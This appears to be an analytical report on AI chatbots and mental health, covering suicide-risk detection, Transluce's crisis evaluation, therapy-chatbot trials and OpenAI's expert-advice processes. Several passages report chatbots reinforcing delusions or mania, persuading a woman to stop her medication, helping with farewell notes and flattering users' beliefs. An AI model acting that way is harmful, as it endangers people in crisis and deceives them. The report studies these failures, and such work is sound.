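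Therapists fit their advice to the person in front of them, and a therapist's poor habit harms only their own patients, whereas a company's policy applies to every user. "Tell your parents" is good advice for many teenagers but dangerous for one whose parents would throw him out for being gay. Calling the police may bring help in one country but risk prosecution in another, where attempting suicide is a crime. Psychiatrist C's insistence on culture matters more here than in a clinic, because a single model may repeat the same mistake everywhere, rather than the varied mistakes that many therapists would make.

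Above all, advisers almost never learn what happened to the user. When researchers invent the messages, as they did for the three psychiatrists, there is no real user and so no outcome to learn. Scoring another 10,000 such replies could therefore make a clinician more consistent without making the scores more accurate.

Few people track the outcomes of real conversations with chatbots. The American Psychological Association wrote in November 2025 that products such as ChatGPT and Character.AI had little or no monitoring after release. Clinicians therefore hear mainly about conversations that went badly wrong. Psychiatric Times (2025) reported that ChatGPT persuaded a woman with severe mental illness that her diagnosis was wrong and that she should stop her medication. Stanford SPIRALS, a research project on chatbot harms, analysed the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm.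 Clinicians can learn from such cases how a conversation goes wrong, but not how often that happens or how many people received similar replies and were fine.

Companies see far more conversations than clinicians do, but they could easily misread them. A user who goes quiet after seeing a hotline number may have called it or may have closed the app in disgust. A user who returns every night may be recovering or may be becoming emotionally reliant on the tool. A developer who counts silence or return visits as success may therefore be counting some harm as success.

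In a 1970 experiment, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients as psychotic or neurotic from personality tests, then built a formula that copied how each clinician weighed the scores. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they copied, because people judge the same evidence differently on different days. An automated grader of chatbot replies might likewise apply clinicians' standards more consistently than clinicians do. But Goldberg could check the formulas against independent diagnoses, while a developer has no comparable record of which replies helped.

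### Suicide is hard to predict even in clinics

Suicide prediction does not meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions, even when the clinician knows the patient. The warning signs are common but suicide is rare, and it may happen years after the assessment.

*Risk Factors for Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) pooled 365 studies from 50 years of research. The usual risk factors, such as depression, hopelessness and earlier self-harm, predicted suicidal thoughts, attempts and deaths only slightly better than chance, and prediction had not improved over the 50 years. But most of the studies tested one factor at a time, which leaves open whether combining several would work better.

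Combining risk factors seems to help only a little. In *Meta-Analysis of Longitudinal Cohort Studies of Suicide Risk Assessment among Psychiatric Patients*, Large, Kaneson and colleagues (2016) pooled 37 studies that used several factors to sort patients into higher and lower risk. Over about five years, 5.5% of the high-risk patients died by suicide, compared with 1.0% of the others. The classification was therefore somewhat informative, but about 19 in 20 high-risk patients did not die by suicide, and 44% of the deaths were among patients classed as lower risk. Extra care may have saved some high-risk patients, which would make the predictions look worse than they were. In its 2022 guideline on self-harm, the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence told clinicians not to use risk scales to predict suicide or to decide who gets treatment.

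Hiring better forecasters therefore won't fix the problem. A company can instead give its software the easier task of recognising that someone is expressing suicidal intent now, rather than predicting what they will do next year. But even a very good detector makes many mistakes at a chatbot's scale.

### Why seven alerts in eight could be wrong

Suppose a chatbot has one billion weekly users and 0.15% of them are at risk, in line with OpenAI's estimate for suicidal planning or intent. Suppose also that a detector catches 95% of the people at risk (its sensitivity) and passes over 99% of everyone else (its specificity).

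The detector finds 1.425 million of the 1.5 million people at risk. It also flags 1% of the other 998.5 million, which is nearly 10 million people. Only about one alert in eight is right. The same detector would do very well in a clinic where one patient in five is at risk:

| | Clinic, 20% at risk | Chatbot, 0.15% at risk | Chatbot, with 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1 billion | 1 billion |
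| At risk | 200 | 1.5 million | 1.5 million |
| Correct alerts | 190 | 1.425 million | 1.425 million |
| False alarms | 8 | 9.985 million | 1.0 million |
| People at risk missed | 10 | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 96% | 12% | 59% |

Psychiatrists learn how seriously to take warning signs by working in settings like the clinic in the first column. Acting on every alert is sound there, but it would be wrong seven times out of eight on a chatbot used by a billion people.

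How much this matters depends on what the alert triggers. If the chatbot only asks whether the person is thinking of suicide, a false alarm causes a moment's awkwardness, and many of the people flagged by mistake may be unhappy enough to welcome the question. Messaging a relative or calling the police by mistake can do real damage. Human review would reduce those mistakes, but at five minutes per alert, it would take about 24,000 people working full time.

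Asking the user about suicidal thoughts also works as a second test. If the user's answer were as accurate as the detector, and its errors were unrelated to the detector's, about 93% of the alerts that passed both tests would be right. The true figure would be lower, since some people deny suicidal thoughts when asked. Having another AI model reread the same message would probably help less, because both models are likely to misclassify an ambiguous sentence.

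### Transluce's test and its unclear half

On 31 August 2026, Transluce published what it calls the most expansive independent evaluation of chatbots' responses to mental-health crises. It created 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, many of them designed as difficult cases. These simulated users talked with 77 variants of models that eight American and Chinese developers had released between May 2024 and July 2026, producing more than 50,000 conversations averaging roughly 20 messages each. Automated graders scored each conversation for 14 behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion or connecting the user with human support.

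Transluce made the simulated users more realistic by using anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how real people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude. It has released the transcripts, the rubrics and a template of its legal agreements with the companies, so outsiders can check the scoring and the terms.

More than 30 clinical experts from organisations including the American Psychological Association, Harvard Medical School, Stanford and Crisis Text Line helped define and validate the behaviours. But Transluce describes only half of the 14 as clinically validated, with a well-understood effect on people in crisis. It calls the rest, which it identified during the evaluation, exploratory and less clear-cut.

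Newer models handled obvious dangers better than older ones. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the simulated conversations, while the newest models did so in about 2% to 36%. Newer models also almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected people with human support much more often.

These rates don't measure how often real users have such conversations, because Transluce deliberately included so many hard cases. They are more useful for comparing models, and the gap between 2% and 36% is large enough that a user's choice of chatbot could matter a great deal. The comparison with older models is weaker, because they were no longer in the consumer apps and Transluce could test them only through the developer interface. The apps' safeguards may have made those models behave differently. Among models it could test both ways, Transluce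 found that the apps showed banners with crisis resources but were not otherwise generally safer.

Creative writing about suicide is one of the unclear behaviours. Recent models will often help with a story or poem even when details suggest it may be about the user's own death. Axios' *Study* (2026) reported that most models were "too willing" to help with such writing and with farewell notes. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that models are poor at detecting the user's distress and that "they'll still help with the task".

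Farewell notes are easier to classify than poems. Writing a note can be a step towards a suicide attempt, and Transluce counts help with one as practical support for preparing to die. A user who wants help with a poem may be a novelist or a grieving brother, or may be someone who finds it easier to express unbearable thoughts through a character. Refusing could take away one of the few ways that someone in the last group can talk about those thoughts. But the poem could also be a rehearsal or a goodbye. A therapist would ask what the poem meant and would have weeks to find out.

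Patients sometimes bring their own poems about death to therapy, but therapists don't write such poems for them. A chatbot will write one on request, perhaps making death sound lovelier than the user could have alone. Clinical training offers little guidance on how that affects someone, because hardly any clinician has tried it. The closest evidence comes from research on news coverage. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) found that suicides rose by about 13% after media reports of a celebrity's suicide. That finding supports caution about glamorous portrayals, but it is weak evidence about a private poem that a user asked for.

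### What clinical knowledge carries over

Clinicians' factual knowledge about illness and danger applies best to chatbots, because the facts are true whoever states them. For example, putting lethal means out of reach prevents deaths. When Britain switched from poisonous coal gas to natural gas in the 1960s and 1970s, suicides by gas almost disappeared and the overall suicide rate fell. A developer therefore has good reason to make a chatbot withhold information about methods and ask suicidal users what lethal means they have at home. It is less certain that users will follow a chatbot's suggestion to leave their pills with a neighbour.

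The evidence that asking about suicide is safe also applies to chatbots, and clinicians can teach developers to recognise symptoms that show up in writing. For example, someone who reports four nights without sleep, feels better than ever and is about to put their savings into a scheme they thought of yesterday may well be manic, and a chatbot should not congratulate them. Clinicians learned this pattern by meeting patients, but the person's written words are enough to recognise it.

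Clinical advice that depends on timing or trust applies much less well to chatbots. If a developer copies therapists' patience with delusions without the long relationship behind it, the chatbot may lack the part of the treatment that helps. Developers have to test this kind of advice with chatbot users, even when every clinician they consult agrees with it.

### What researchers say is still unknown

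Psychologists and civil-society leaders met at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill on 19 and 20 October 2026 to discuss AI's psychological effects, according to the AI Psychological Research Coalition's *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026). The coalition had launched in February with the support of campaign groups, including the children's charity Fairplay (2026). SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026), drawing on the coalition's account, lists seven areas in which participants agreed that research is urgently needed:

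- mental illness, including crises and deaths
- thinking, learning and self-control
- relationships and attachment
- how people manage their emotions and form an identity
- overreliance and use that resembles addiction
- how people get information and decide what is true
- the development of children and adolescents

That list covers nearly everything a developer might ask an adviser about, so it is too broad to show which facts are missing. A coalition that includes campaigners also has an interest in calling the matter urgent. But groups with less of a campaigning role have reached similar conclusions. SmarterArticles reports that a World Health Organization workshop in January called for tracking long-term outcomes such as emotional dependence. In *The Lancet Psychiatry* in July, Jake Linardon and 19 co-authors described research on AI in mental health care as fragmented, with inconsistent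 standards. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* sets out much of what is known and unknown, and the only consensus it attempts is that the field urgently needs more research.

Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist who helped convene the conference, told NPR that more than half of the 2,000-plus middle-school pupils he surveyed in one US state used chatbots. About two to four in every classroom said they would rather interact with an AI than with another child. He said they were using chatbots for reasons they "would not share with their parents and teachers". Child psychologists rely heavily on parents and teachers to learn about a child's life, so they may be missing much of this.

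Dalia Hashad of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that partnered in the event, said that even the companies do not understand the psychological damage their products can cause. Outsiders cannot easily check her claim because the companies hold the conversation data. In written answers to the US Senate, Prinstein (2025) had argued for requiring companies to give independent researchers access.

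## What do trials show about whether these tools help?

In trials, researchers follow users and measure what happens to them, which can provide some of the information that clinicians and companies lack. In several trials, people who used a chatbot became less depressed than people who received nothing. Few researchers have compared a chatbot with another kind of help, and the main trials were not designed to treat people in crisis or people with psychosis.

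### The Therabot trial

The best-known trial tested Therabot, a purpose-built tool that the psychiatrist Michael Heinz and the psychologist Nicholas Jacobson began developing at Dartmouth College in 2019. Therabot was the first generative mental-health chatbot to improve patients' symptoms in a published trial, according to VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026).

Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues recruited 210 American adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms for *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025). They randomly assigned 106 to use the chatbot Therabot for four weeks and 104 to a waiting list, whose members got the app after eight weeks. Therabot users received daily prompts to talk to it and spent an average of more than six hours doing so.

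The participants had substantial symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers sorted them by a screening questionnaire, although Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) says they had diagnoses. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care*, a review from October 2026, points out that the eating-disorder group did not have an established disorder.

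The table shows the average change in symptom scores. Negative numbers are improvements. Each condition has its own scale, so only figures for the same condition are comparable.

| Symptoms | Therabot users | Waiting list | Difference | Waiting list's change as a share of Therabot users' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, 4 weeks | −6.13 | −2.63 | −3.50 | 43% |
| Depression, 8 weeks | −7.93 | −4.22 | −3.71 | 53% |
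| Anxiety, 4 weeks | −2.32 | −0.13 | −2.19 | 6% |
| Anxiety, 8 weeks | −3.18 | −1.11 | −2.07 | 35% |
| Eating-disorder concerns, 4 weeks | −9.83 | −1.66 | −8.17 | 17% |
| Eating-disorder concerns, 8 weeks | −10.23 | −3.70 | −6.53 | 36% |

Over four weeks, Therabot users' depression fell by 6.1 points on the PHQ-9, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. It also fell by 2.6 points among people still waiting to use Therabot. People tend to join a trial when they feel unusually bad, and many would feel better a month later anyway, so only the 3.5-point difference between the groups is evidence that Therabot helped.

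Press reports often gave the larger figure. ScienceBlog's *AI Therapist Matches Human Care in Groundbreaking Mental Health Trial* reported a 51% reduction in depression, which is the fall among Therabot users alone. If both groups started at about the same level, people on the waiting list improved by 22% to 27%, depending on whether the 51% refers to four weeks or eight. Therabot's own effect was therefore roughly half the reported 51%.

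The claim that Therabot matched human care is weaker still, because the trial had no group that saw a therapist. Users rated their bond with Therabot about as highly as patients in other research rate their bond with a therapist, but those ratings measure how users felt about the tool. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) more accurately described the result as an improvement over a waiting list.

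The effect sizes that researchers report can be hard to compare, because researchers calculate them in different ways. One common measure, Cohen's d, divides the difference between groups by the usual spread in scores, so that researchers can compare trials that used different scales. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Heinz and colleagues reported values of 0.85 to 0.90 for Therabot's effect on depression, which they calculated from odds ratios. Dividing the 3.5-point difference between groups by the spread in people's changes, about 6 points, gives 0.58. Both methods are legitimate, but someone who ranks Therabot's 0.9 above another tool's 0.5 may be comparing results from two different formulas.

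Staff also monitored Therabot during the trial. They stepped in 15 times over suicidal thoughts and 13 times because Therabot had given medical advice, according to *What 2026 Research Says About AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a blog post by a company that sells a therapist-led alternative. That is about one intervention for every four users. A company that released a similar tool without such staff could not assume the same results, particularly for safety.

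Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own symptoms, so those given the tool may have reported more improvement because they were hopeful, and those on the waiting list may have reported less because they were disappointed. The Dartmouth team had also built the tool it was testing. An independent trial with a stronger comparison condition would be better evidence than another waiting-list trial by the same team.

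### A purpose-built tool against ChatGPT

A trial that compares a tool with a waiting list shows whether the tool is better than waiting. A developer deciding whether to build a specialized tool also needs to know whether it would be better than the general-purpose chatbot already on most people's phones.

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 147 adults who were not in psychiatric treatment. One group used ChatMind, an app based on solution-focused therapy, which steers people towards small steps they can take now. A second group talked to ChatGPT, then running mainly on GPT-4o, as if it were an AI therapist. Both groups were supposed to have nine conversations over three weeks. A third group only filled in the questionnaires.

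How well ChatMind appears to have worked depends on the comparison:

| ChatMind users' depression scores compared with | Difference in PHQ-9 points |
|---|---|
| Their own scores at the start | −2.0 |
| The change among people who only filled in questionnaires | −2.7 |
| The change among ChatGPT users | −0.2 |

The first difference is smaller than the second because the questionnaire group got slightly worse. A fall within the treated group can therefore understate an effect as well as overstate it, although it is more familiar for the comparison group to improve, as it did with Therabot.

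In Kuta and colleagues' trial, people who used ChatGPT, which lacks ChatMind's therapeutic design, improved almost as much as people who used ChatMind. Without the ChatGPT group, the researchers could have credited that design with the whole improvement.

The trial was too small to show that ChatMind and ChatGPT are equally good. Its results are compatible with ChatMind being 2.6 points better or 2.2 points worse. Either gap would be about as large as the benefit of using a chatbot at all.

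The evidence that either chatbot helped is also fragile. Neither made a clear difference to anxiety, well-being or a second measure of depression, and neither produced the 3.3-point difference that Kuta and colleagues treat as the smallest that matters to patients. The probability of seeing a difference like ChatMind's by chance was 0.046, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The researchers had counted only differences in ChatMind's favour, which is allowed because they had declared it in advance. Counting differences in either direction would have given about 0.09.

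Many people also dropped out. According to the paper's text, 60% to 65% of each group completed the final survey, but a table lists two thirds of ChatMind users as dropouts. Most participants already liked the idea of AI therapy, and the researchers recruited some through another app from ChatMind's parent company.

More people finished all nine conversations with ChatGPT (62%) than with ChatMind (39%). But ChatGPT users reported their own progress, while the researchers could check ChatMind sessions in the app. The extra steps needed to access ChatMind may also have discouraged people.

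### What a good comparison would hold constant

ChatGPT may have helped because its replies were useful, or because people set aside time for themselves and expected to feel better. In *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*, Druart, Faria and colleagues (2026) explain that such effects are a particular problem for chatbots because an engaging, apparently caring program raises people's expectations in a way that a page of information does not. Researchers who compare the two may therefore credit the therapy with a benefit that came from the attention.

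Druart and colleagues say a comparison may need to match the chatbot's look, notifications and level of interaction, as well as the time people spend with it. For a tool that teaches people to question fearful thoughts, that could mean an equally friendly chatbot that talks about their week without teaching the technique. But if friendly chat is itself part of what helps, such a close match will hide a real benefit. The team has not yet reported how often published trials match their comparisons well.

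The best comparison also depends on who will use the results. Knowing that a tool works better than a waiting list is useful to someone who would otherwise get no help, but a health service thinking of replacing therapists needs to know how the tool compares with them. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a September 2026 review of earlier reviews, found too few studies that made this comparison with therapists.

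A trial of 540 people made a somewhat stronger comparison, between Limbic, another purpose-built tool, and digital workbooks. *What 2026 Research Says About AI Mental Health Chatbots* reports that the Limbic group used the tool 2.4 times as much as the others used the workbooks. Anxiety fell further among those who used Limbic's personalisation features, but they chose to do so and may have been more motivated from the start. The trial is therefore better evidence that people prefer a conversation to a workbook than that the conversation treats anxiety.

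### What the pooled trials show

*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, a meta-analysis from November 2026, combined the results of multiple trials. It found a small-to-medium benefit for depression (an effect size of 0.40) across ten studies with 1,301 participants, and practically no benefit for anxiety (0.03) across eight studies with 1,161 participants.

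The depression results varied a lot from study to study, so 0.40 is a poor forecast of any one tool's effect. The anxiety results were consistent, which makes Therabot's much larger effect on anxiety an outlier. Therabot's users had substantial anxiety at the start, and people with mild symptoms have less room to improve. That could explain the larger effect, but so could the comparison with a waiting list, or chance.

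The same pattern appeared in the first randomised trial of a mental-health chatbot. Students either used Woebot, a scripted chatbot, for two weeks or only received information. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reports a benefit for depression (an effect size of about 0.44) but no significant difference between the groups in anxiety.

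Most of the older research is on scripted chatbots like Woebot, and its results may not apply to chatbots that write their own replies. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, published in December 2025, analysed the two kinds separately. It found that scripted chatbots helped modestly with depression, particularly when compared with groups that received nothing, but that trials of the newer kind had too few participants for a firm conclusion.

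More reviews have not settled whether these tools help, because many of them count the same trials. The September 2026 review found that some reviews reached opposite conclusions from largely the same trials. It also rated many of the trials at high or unclear risk of bias and found the evidence on symptoms inconclusive.

For people who are generally well, the effects look very small. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of a well-being app that students used for roughly 5 to 20 minutes a week. The app group ended slightly calmer and more positive than the comparison group, by about 0.04 on a standardised scale. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly. Low use could explain these results as easily as a weak app could.

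### Where the 16% figure comes from

Writers on AI and mental health often say that only 16% of studies of chatbots built on large language models have tested clinical efficacy. The figure comes from a 2025 systematic review in *World Psychiatry* by Hua, Siddals, Ma and colleagues, who sorted 160 studies of mental-health chatbots from 2020 to 2024 into three stages. Researchers check the chatbot's replies in the first stage, check whether people will use it in the second, and measure whether symptoms improve in the third.

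Among studies of chatbots built on large language models, 16% had reached the third stage and 77% were still at the first. Across all 160 studies, including those of scripted chatbots, 47% had tested efficacy.

The 16% is a share of studies, so it does not measure how many products have been tested or how many work. A trial that found no benefit would count towards it. The figure covers studies only up to the end of 2024, before Heinz and colleagues published the Therabot results.

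An updated percentage might not be a good measure of progress either. Researchers can test a chatbot's replies in days, while a trial takes months. If 10 of 60 studies are efficacy trials, the share is 17%. Add 10 more trials and 80 more tests of replies, and the share drops to 13% even though the number of trials has doubled. Someone who wants to know how strong the evidence is would learn more from counting the good trials and reading what they compared.

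Earlier-stage research continues. In *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT-4o chatbot with simulated users and clinical experts. The October 2026 review of eating-disorder tools describes a second-stage pilot of the chatbot WellnessBot in 26 adults with eating disorders, with no randomised comparison.

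### What researchers know about harm

A trial that finds an average benefit can still miss harm to a few people. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, searched for research on such harm between September and November 2025 and found 119 articles:

| Topic | Articles | Main kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Harms in general | 32 | Essays, editorials and theory |
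| Use for mental-health support | 29 | Tests of chatbots' replies (18 articles) |
| Emotional dependence | 36 | Surveys linking use and symptoms at one moment (19 articles) |
| Weaker thinking or learning | 15 | Mixed, including 3 experiments |
| Delusions and psychosis | 7 | Theory (6 articles) and 1 test of replies |

Reports of the review often mention 22 kinds of harm. All 22 come from the 32 articles in the first row, which contain no new data. Diel and colleagues counted how many of those articles raised each concern. Privacy came up in 13, false information in 12 and flattery of the user's beliefs in nine, while only one discussed the distress a sudden shutdown might cause. These counts show what experts worry about but don't measure how often each harm happens.

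Diel and colleagues write that for most of the 22, both the rate and the effect on users remain unclear. The tests of replies show that chatbots can respond badly in a crisis, but users may ignore a bad reply, and nobody has measured how many users are harmed by one. The only survey in that group of articles suggested that few regular users had encountered harmful content.

Evidence of cause and effect is strongest for thinking and learning, where a few experiments found that people did worse on a task after having a chatbot do similar work. The review found one experiment on emotional dependence, the OpenAI and MIT trial, and none on psychosis, a harm that features in some of the most serious lawsuits.

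Diel and colleagues also left out studies that were mainly about benefits, even if they mentioned harms, so they would have missed any harms recorded in efficacy trials. But those trials often keep poor records. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials* (2024) found that only 55 of 171 trials of mental-health apps reported on adverse events. In the 13 groups of app users with usable figures, 6.7% of people got worse. Some of them would have got worse without an app, so that rate doesn't measure the harm apps cause, just as the 51% fall doesn't measure Therabot's benefit.

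### Do the results apply to ChatGPT, and to newer models?

Results for a purpose-built tool do not necessarily apply to a general-purpose chatbot. Therabot's users signed up for help with a particular problem, received reminders and had staff watching for danger. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a work email and ends up describing a divorce has none of this. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) notes that trials of specialised tools do not examine this kind of use. It adds that people use digital mental-health programmes far less in ordinary life than in trials.

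The trial by Kuta and colleagues is more directly relevant, and it suggests that ChatGPT can provide some of the same short-term relief. But its ChatGPT users also followed a schedule, with nine planned conversations, so the trial can't show what happens to someone who talks to ChatGPT for three hours every night.

The age of the models matters more for safety than for average benefit. If people feel better because they put a worry into words or plan a walk with a friend, a newer model can probably help at least as well, but its safety may be quite different. In Transluce's tests, GPT-4o reinforced delusions or mania far more often than the newest models did. ChatGPT users in the trial by Kuta and colleagues mostly had GPT-4o, and the researchers reported no safety incidents. Both results can be true, because a trial with a few dozen fairly healthy users will seldom include anyone who is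 becoming psychotic.

A newer model could also lose some of the benefit found in earlier trials. If a company makes its chatbot refer people to other help more readily, or say less about their feelings, the change may protect a few users in danger but disappoint many others. Trials done before the change cannot measure either effect.

### Which users the evidence covers

Adults with mild or moderate depression are the best-studied group. For them, these tools probably provide some short-term relief compared with doing nothing, though the size of the benefit is uncertain. The evidence that they help with anxiety is weaker. The trials followed people for only weeks, so they cannot show whether the benefit lasts. They also don't justify advising someone to choose a chatbot over a therapist.

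Staff responded to suicidal thoughts during the Therabot trial, so its results do not justify leaving a suicidal person alone with a chatbot. A fall in average depression scores also does not show that fewer people attempted suicide. For people in crisis, the better evidence is on specific steps, such as the short exchange about crisis services in the Koko trial.

These trials provide no evidence that the tools help people with psychosis. The evidence that chatbots make psychosis worse comes mainly from individual cases and tests of chatbots' replies. Developers therefore have to rely on clinical knowledge of the illness, and good results in depressed adults are no reason to relax the safeguards.

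The evidence for minors is also thin. Heinz and colleagues enrolled only adults, as did Kuta and colleagues. Kuhlmeier and colleagues designed a chatbot for depressed young people but did not test it on patients in their study. A 2025 meta-analysis of chatbots for young people, cited by Kuta and colleagues, included only three studies of generative chatbots. Diel and colleagues describe a study that surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. Teenagers who are already anxious or depressed may therefore be the most likely to become dependent on chatbots, even though nobody has shown that these tools help them.

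## How do AI companies collect expert advice and turn it into model behaviour?

Trials leave many design questions open, so companies rely on experts' judgement to answer them. How much that judgement shapes a chatbot depends on who picks the experts, what the company shows them and what its staff do with the answers.

### Who picks the experts and what they see

OpenAI has a standing council, mostly of researchers, that advises on its general approach (OpenAI, *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI*, 2025). It also has a Global Physician Network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries, some of whom write and rate replies. The company employs clinicians and has announced a partnership with the American Psychological Association (OpenAI, *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI*, 2026). Outside evaluators such as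 Transluce test its models and publish the results.

| Form of advice | Who chooses the experts | Who pays them | What they see | What happens to the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing council | The company | OpenAI announced no terms | Briefings and questions from the company | The company decides whether to follow or publish it |
| Clinician network | The company | OpenAI announced no terms | Prompts and replies the company selects | It feeds into training and tests, and the company publishes totals |
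| Staff clinicians | The company | The company | Internal plans and data | It can become company policy, usually in private |
| Professional body | Mostly the body itself | OpenAI announced no terms | Whatever the company shares | The body can publish its own guidance, which does not bind the company |
| Outside evaluator | The evaluator | Varies | Public products, plus any data the company agrees to share | The evaluator publishes it, but the company can ignore it |

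The advisers with the most access tend to be the least independent. A staff clinician can object to a feature months before launch, in the meeting where colleagues decide on it, but may risk their job if they object publicly. Outside evaluators, who can publish embarrassing results, often don't see a model until millions of people have started using it.

Evaluators also need a company's permission to see anything the public cannot. Transluce needed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for part of its evaluation. Following AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, it disclosed the conditions of its work. This lets readers check whether a company could have influenced the result.

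Outside evaluations can also have commercial links. *K-Bench* (2026) tested chatbots in high-risk mental-health conversations. Six named clinicians rated the transcripts after training on the rubric, and a panel included people with experience of mental illness and of running services. The work was funded by the ESRC Digital Good Network, a British research network, and Kivira Health, which paid for the engineering. Some of the authors were affiliated with Kivira Health. The researchers disclosed all this, whereas OpenAI gave only totals and specialties for its clinician network.

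OpenAI also funds outside research. In December 2025 it offered up to $2 million for independent studies of AI and mental health, and it received more than 1,000 applications, according to its *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025). The company's own experts chose the winners. Grant holders may reach their own conclusions, but OpenAI decided which questions to fund.

### OpenAI's council and its missing specialists

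OpenAI announced the council on 14 October 2025, seven weeks after Adam Raine's parents sued. It had already consulted some members informally while building its parental controls. These members helped decide which controls to build first and how to notify parents when a teenager seemed to be in distress, and their feedback shaped the tone of the notifications.

This contribution was useful but narrow. Better wording could not have helped if alerts failed to arrive, as Common Sense Media's testers later reported.

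The council's role is to advise, ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. It cannot stop a product. OpenAI wrote, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." The advisers' names are public, but the company did not promise to publish their advice or explain why it rejected any of it, so outsiders cannot tell whether the advisers made a difference.

The council began with eight members, from institutions including Stanford and Oxford, according to *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council* (Becker's Behavioral Health). By June 2026, OpenAI's page listed six and no longer named Andrew Przybylski, an Oxford professor who studies human behaviour and technology, or Sara Johansen, a psychiatrist who founded a digital mental-health clinic at Stanford. The page still carried its original date and did not mention the change, so a new reader would assume the council had started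 with six members.

Johansen had moved to OpenAI, and by August 2026 she was its head of mental health and well-being product policy. That job probably gives her much more influence over ChatGPT than her council seat did, but the council lost an outside adviser and its membership now leans further towards research. OpenAI's page describes none of the remaining six as a psychiatrist. Five study young people's media use, child development, computing, digital games for mental health and technology-based treatment, and the sixth, Robert Ross, is a former paediatrician who works in public health.

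The council, which OpenAI assembled to advise on its overall approach, also had no suicide-prevention specialist, as Ars Technica pointed out in *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*. One member, Munmun De Choudhury, has studied signs of suicidal thoughts in social-media posts, and OpenAI says its separate network of clinicians includes specialists in crisis intervention.

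### What the American Psychological Association agreed to do

OpenAI announced its partnership with the American Psychological Association on 6 August 2026, after the two had jointly hosted a meeting of clinicians, researchers, educators and young people earlier in the year. Most of the work they described was still to come:

- advice to help parents support healthy use and recognise when an adult should step in
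- resources to help clinicians and school psychologists spot overreliance and respond to it
- meetings with teenagers, families and professionals about how young people use AI and where existing services fall short

This could all be useful, but it does not directly change how ChatGPT replies. OpenAI says the partnership can "over time" help inform stronger safeguards. The announcement does not give the association power to approve a model or feature, so its involvement does not mean it endorses ChatGPT's replies.

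A professional body has one advantage over a company's own council because it can publish criticism under its own name. The association did so in November 2025, when it criticised the poor monitoring of ChatGPT and similar products. The association's experts also helped with Transluce's evaluation. It can continue such work alongside the partnership, provided the partnership does not make it more reluctant to criticise OpenAI.

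### One judgement's route into ChatGPT

The clinician network works more directly on ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI's October 2025 announcement gives the example of a user who says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. OpenAI has to decide whether the remark is harmless or a sign of emotional reliance, and how ChatGPT should answer.

OpenAI describes a five-step process: define the problem, start measuring it, check the approach with outside experts, change the model or product, and keep measuring. Clinicians can therefore influence a judgement at several points, but the company defines the problem before they review its approach.

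#### Defining the harm

OpenAI's definition separates emotional reliance from healthy use, but the user's remark could fit either. The user may have many friends and simply enjoy ChatGPT, or may have stopped seeing anyone.

The company also decided which harms to work on first. It chose psychosis and mania because it considered them relatively common emergencies with severe symptoms. It left the most acute form of depression to its existing work on suicide. Clinicians agreed with these priorities, but reviewers are more likely to correct a draft's details than to notice omissions, such as users who are severely depressed but not suicidal.

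#### Writing the guide

OpenAI then writes its definitions into detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies. These describe the features of a sensitive conversation and the replies the company does and does not want. The general principles are in the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for its models. One is that ChatGPT should support and respect users' real-world relationships. In its October announcement, OpenAI gave examples of the replies it wants but did not include the guides.

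In the example, ChatGPT thanks the user and says it is there to add to what other people give them, not replace it. It says real people can surprise and challenge the user, adds that "you deserve connection with others too", and asks what makes talking to an AI feel easier.

Clinicians could reasonably disagree about this reply. Psychiatrist B might like its warmth and its closing question, which could reveal that the user fears being judged. Someone more worried about reliance might object to ChatGPT's offer to "be here anytime". Laestadius and Campos-Castillo might worry that the reply reminds an isolated person of the friends they lack. Choosing this reply in a guide settles the disagreement for every later user who makes a similar remark.

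#### Asking clinicians

More than 170 members of the network did at least one of four things for the October update:

- write ideal replies to mental-health prompts
- analyse the model's replies from a clinical point of view
- rate the safety of replies from different models
- give general guidance on OpenAI's approach

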